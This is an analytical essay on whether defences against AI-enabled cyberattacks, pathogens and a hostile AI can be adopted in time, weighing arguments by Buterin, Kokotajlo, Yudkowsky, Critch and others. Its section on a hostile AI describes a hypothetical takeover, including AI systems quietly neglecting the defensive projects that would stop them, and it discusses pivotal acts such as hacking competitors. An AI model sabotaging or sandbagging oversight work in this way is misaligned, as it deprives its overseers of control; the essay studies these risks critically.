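For cyberattacks, there is good evidence that offensive capability spreads fast and that protection has low coverage. Open-weight models follow the frontier within months, and organisations often patch more slowly than attackers act. The premise that the harm is irreversible is much weaker, because a company can usually restore its files or claim on its insurance, and frequent attacks give defenders many chances to learn which measures work. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between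 attack and defence for a while, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with safer browsers, automated testing and better patching, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Even so, the worms caused billions of dollars of damage while defenders were learning.

Recovery is harder when many organisations need help at once. Fifty utilities attacked in different months can lend each other engineers and spare parts, but if attackers hit all fifty on one day, each needs its own. An attack that destroyed many large transformers could leave some places short of power for years. The argument from speed is therefore stronger for coordinated attacks on infrastructure than for ordinary ransomware.

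A pathogen copies itself, so one successful release could kill millions of people before anyone learned from it. The premise that offensive capability spreads fast is less secure for biological attacks, because the evidence that AI helps novices is weak and people still have to do the laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, but its attempts at biological attacks had failed. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with AI would do much better.

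The number of people protected in time depends partly on whether defenders can install protection before they know which pathogen they face. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. These rough estimates help show how much depends on coverage.

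An 18-fold reduction means the measures block about 94% of infections in the encounters they cover. If they cover only half of all encounters, transmission falls by less than half. Under the formula used for respirators and air filters, they have to cover 71% of encounters to stop a disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to three others, and 99% if each would pass it to 15, which is within the usual range for measles. Even if the defences work, as Buterin argues, he could therefore be wrong that they would stop an outbreak in time.

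### An AI system acting against people

A hostile frontier AI system would leave defenders no adaptation buffer. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but Yudkowsky argues that problems may first appear when a system is capable enough that one mistake could kill everyone. He calls this the "first critical try". Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that there may be only one chance to control AI systems that are rapidly designing their own successors.

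Buterin argues that defence would not be hopeless even then. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a hostile AI covers the prairies with factories and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can build those factories, the second strongest can install air filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings. The defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI that is already powerful might not risk an attack that could fail even partly.

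He says this would work only if people or AI systems independent of the hostile AI control local defences, the hostile AI cannot hack all those defences at once, and it does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) doubts that these conditions would hold. By that stage the leading companies may have merged, and the AI systems asked to build the defences may be the hostile ones. Those systems could work on many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Kokotajlo thinks that even a loyal AI would probably lose if it were six months behind, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

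In the same discussion, Tom Davidson pointed out that an AI takeover would also need years of physical construction, so a delay of six months might not matter much. He also suggested asking human experts to list the best defensive projects and comparing their list with the AI's, because a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would struggle to agree on whether an AI was sabotaging the work or merely had different priorities. Davidson's point about construction is weaker if the AI can rely on people who trust it instead of needing robots and factories.

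### When the defence does not work yet

Slow adoption is the problem if everyone who needs a defence would be safe once they had it. If they would still be in danger, installing it faster cannot save them, and somebody has to invent a better one.

Software patches for known flaws usually pass this test, but vaccines for pathogens that nobody has identified fail it. Whether far-ultraviolet lamps pass is unknown, because nobody has shown that they have a large effect on human infections. Even a great deal of effort may not produce an adequate defence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War plan to intercept nuclear missiles, but could not make it reliable enough.

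Buterin expects defence to win eventually in software. He argues that if developers have the best tools for finding flaws, they can run them before every release and leave attackers nothing to find. He cites a falling trend in errors per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because an AI tool compiled the figures. Although he expects flaws to persist in less important software and wherever people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, he claims that systems on which people's lives depend can become secure. But many of those systems run on the equipment that owners replace most slowly.

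People lack the knowledge they would need to defend against a hostile AI. Yudkowsky thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without one, they have to make the discoveries themselves. A two-year delay is long enough to finish a two-year installation programme, but nobody knows how much closer it would bring a discovery.

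### Defenders speed up, and attackers have delays too

Buterin's main reply is that AI will speed up defenders as well as attackers. But fixed waits, such as clinical trials and maintenance windows, stay the same length as everything else gets faster, so they eventually determine whether defenders can keep up. Defenders can avoid some of these waits by doing the work before there is a threat, for example by installing air filters.

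Yudkowsky doubts that defences will arrive in time. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before cases appeared. One missing product proves little, but it illustrates how even an easily built defence may have no customers until the harm has started.

Attackers also need time to acquire skills and materials. This helps a great deal against recoverable harm, where total damage depends on what most attackers can do. For irreversible harm, the fastest attacker matters most. If $n$ independent groups each prepare at a constant rate and need $G$ years on average, the first is ready after an average of

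$$\frac{G}{n}$$

years. With 50 groups that each need ten years, that is about ten weeks. The formula exaggerates the danger, because every real project takes some minimum time and most groups give up. Still, if AI encourages more groups to try, the first success can come sooner even if the typical group gets no faster.

### Protecting the most important points first

Defenders can concentrate on the places where protection matters most. A fix from one large software supplier protects millions of customers, and a small number of DNA providers supply most of the world's laboratories. Buterin similarly argues that giving everyone a loyal AI to check what they read for manipulation by another AI may take too long, but politicians, civil servants and key employees could have one much sooner.

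If defenders protect the most important systems first, attackers can choose other targets. If the most important 5% of systems account for half of the possible damage, protecting all of them still leaves the other half. That may be tolerable when the losses are recoverable. In a pandemic, protecting hospitals and power workers first would help a country keep functioning, but the virus could keep spreading among everyone else. Protecting some targets first works best where an attack has to pass through them. Owners of critical infrastructure are also often the slowest to install protection.

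### When more effort on both sides favours defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, both suggest that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth helps attackers at first and defenders later. They explain why in an article for War on the Rocks. When each side finds few flaws, extra searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed, but eventually defenders find every flaw and attackers have none left to exploit.

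A simple version shows both the effect and its main weakness. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, each side independently finds a share $p$ of them, and defenders fix a share $q$ of those they find before anyone attacks. The number that attackers can use is

$$N\,p\,(1-qp).$$

The table gives this number for a program with 100 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix three quarters | Defenders fix a quarter |
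|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 31 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 70 |
| 100% | 0 | 25 | 75 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger peaks when each side finds half of the flaws, then falls to zero as both find the rest. If defenders fix only a share $q$ of the flaws they find, the peak comes when each side finds a share $p=1/(2q)$ of all flaws. When $q$ is below one half, this peak is above one and can't be reached, so more searching always helps attackers. Slow repair, like that of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, can therefore remove the long-run advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

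The advantage also disappears if developers add new flaws so quickly that neither side ever finds more than a small share.

### What history can show

*Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises a broader reason for optimism from Maxwell Tabarrok. Over the past century, people became far better at both attack and defence in computing and biology, but the balance did not shift much, and attacks did not become more common relative to use of the technology. He thinks AI may follow the same pattern.

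Part of the evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe objects that such deaths do not measure the balance between offence and defence. If a weapon makes attack much easier, for instance, countries may avoid war because they fear retaliation, and deaths may fall.

A stable average can also hide the short periods of great danger that the argument from speed is about. The early internet worms hardly affect a century-long average, but for a time defenders could not keep up with them. A similar period involving an engineered pathogen could do permanent harm even if the balance between attack and defense later returned to normal. The record is therefore more reassuring about attacks that societies can recover from than about dangers that have never occurred.

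*You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* adds that a technology has no fixed offence-defence balance, because its effect depends on how rival states react. Even a defence can be destabilising. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might feel free to attack, so its rivals would have reason to build more missiles or strike first. Air filters and software patches threaten nobody in this way, so the objection is weak against most of the defences Buterin wants.

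### From "too slow" to a decisive act

Even if all five premises were true, concluding that someone should attempt a decisive act would also require showing that the act would be faster than gradual protection, available to someone in time, and less dangerous than the gap it is meant to close.

The example of a 2% yearly risk shows how demanding this is. Suppose that gradual protection closes the gap after five years, which leaves a total risk of 9.6%. A decisive act takes two years to prepare and has an even chance of ending the danger at once. If it doesn't work, gradual protection still finishes on schedule. Let $c$ be the chance that the act itself causes a catastrophe. The total risk is then

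$$1-0.98^2\,(1-c)\left(0.5+0.5\times 0.98^3\right).$$

If the act is harmless, the risk falls to 6.8%, but if $c$ is 5%, it rises to 11.4%. The act is worth attempting only if $c$ is below about 3%. With a higher yearly risk or a longer gap, it could be worthwhile at a higher $c$. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of any of them.

It is especially doubtful that a pivotal act will be available. Yudkowsky argues that no AI is both weak enough to be safe without careful control and strong enough to stop every other project. A pivotal act therefore requires a very powerful AI that its makers can control, which he says the world is not on course to build. So the argument from speed also applies to his own remedy, because developers would have to solve the control problem before a competitor released something dangerous.

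Planning for the act could also raise the danger long before anyone attempts it. Critch's examples of the act include hacking competitors, destroying their chips, running media campaigns to shut them down, and making threats. A company with such plans would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other developers would learn of the plans as staff moved between companies, and out of fear they would take more risks to finish first. Once the company could act, it would face pressure to do so quickly, before others could stop it. Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI developers to plan their use.

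A state that tried to gain a monopoly would have similar problems. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to spot a giant national AI project by satellite and sabotage it before it was finished. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter every major power from trying, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. One danger of this standoff is that a country might mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. Buterin's objection applies even to a successful monopoly, because nobody else could resist the leader's AI if it turned out to be hostile.

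Defenders of pivotal acts reply that spreading the work among many institutions can make a plan sound gentler than it is. Critch's example of a pivotal process includes a much more secure internet and a worldwide network of devices that disable rogue AI systems. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. Extra participants can also slow the most careful developers while careless ones continue. These objections to Critch's example are reasonable, but they do not apply to most gradual protection. A hospital, for example, can patch its servers without the consent of other countries.

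Forceful restrictions can also delay defences. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read encrypted messages, because it feared that criminals would use the technology. Courts and later governments removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, it would have held back one of the internet's most important protections.

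Some steps are fast and forceful without being permanent or giving one actor control. In the emergency pause that Buterin proposes, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The bodies could not exempt one country or company, because the same signatures would keep every chip running. Buterin sees the pause only as a way to gain time for defences, since he expects a laptop to match a supercomputer within about five years. The pause also has its own adoption lag, because manufacturers would have to build the control into their chips, and data centres would have to replace most of their existing chips, before the emergency began.
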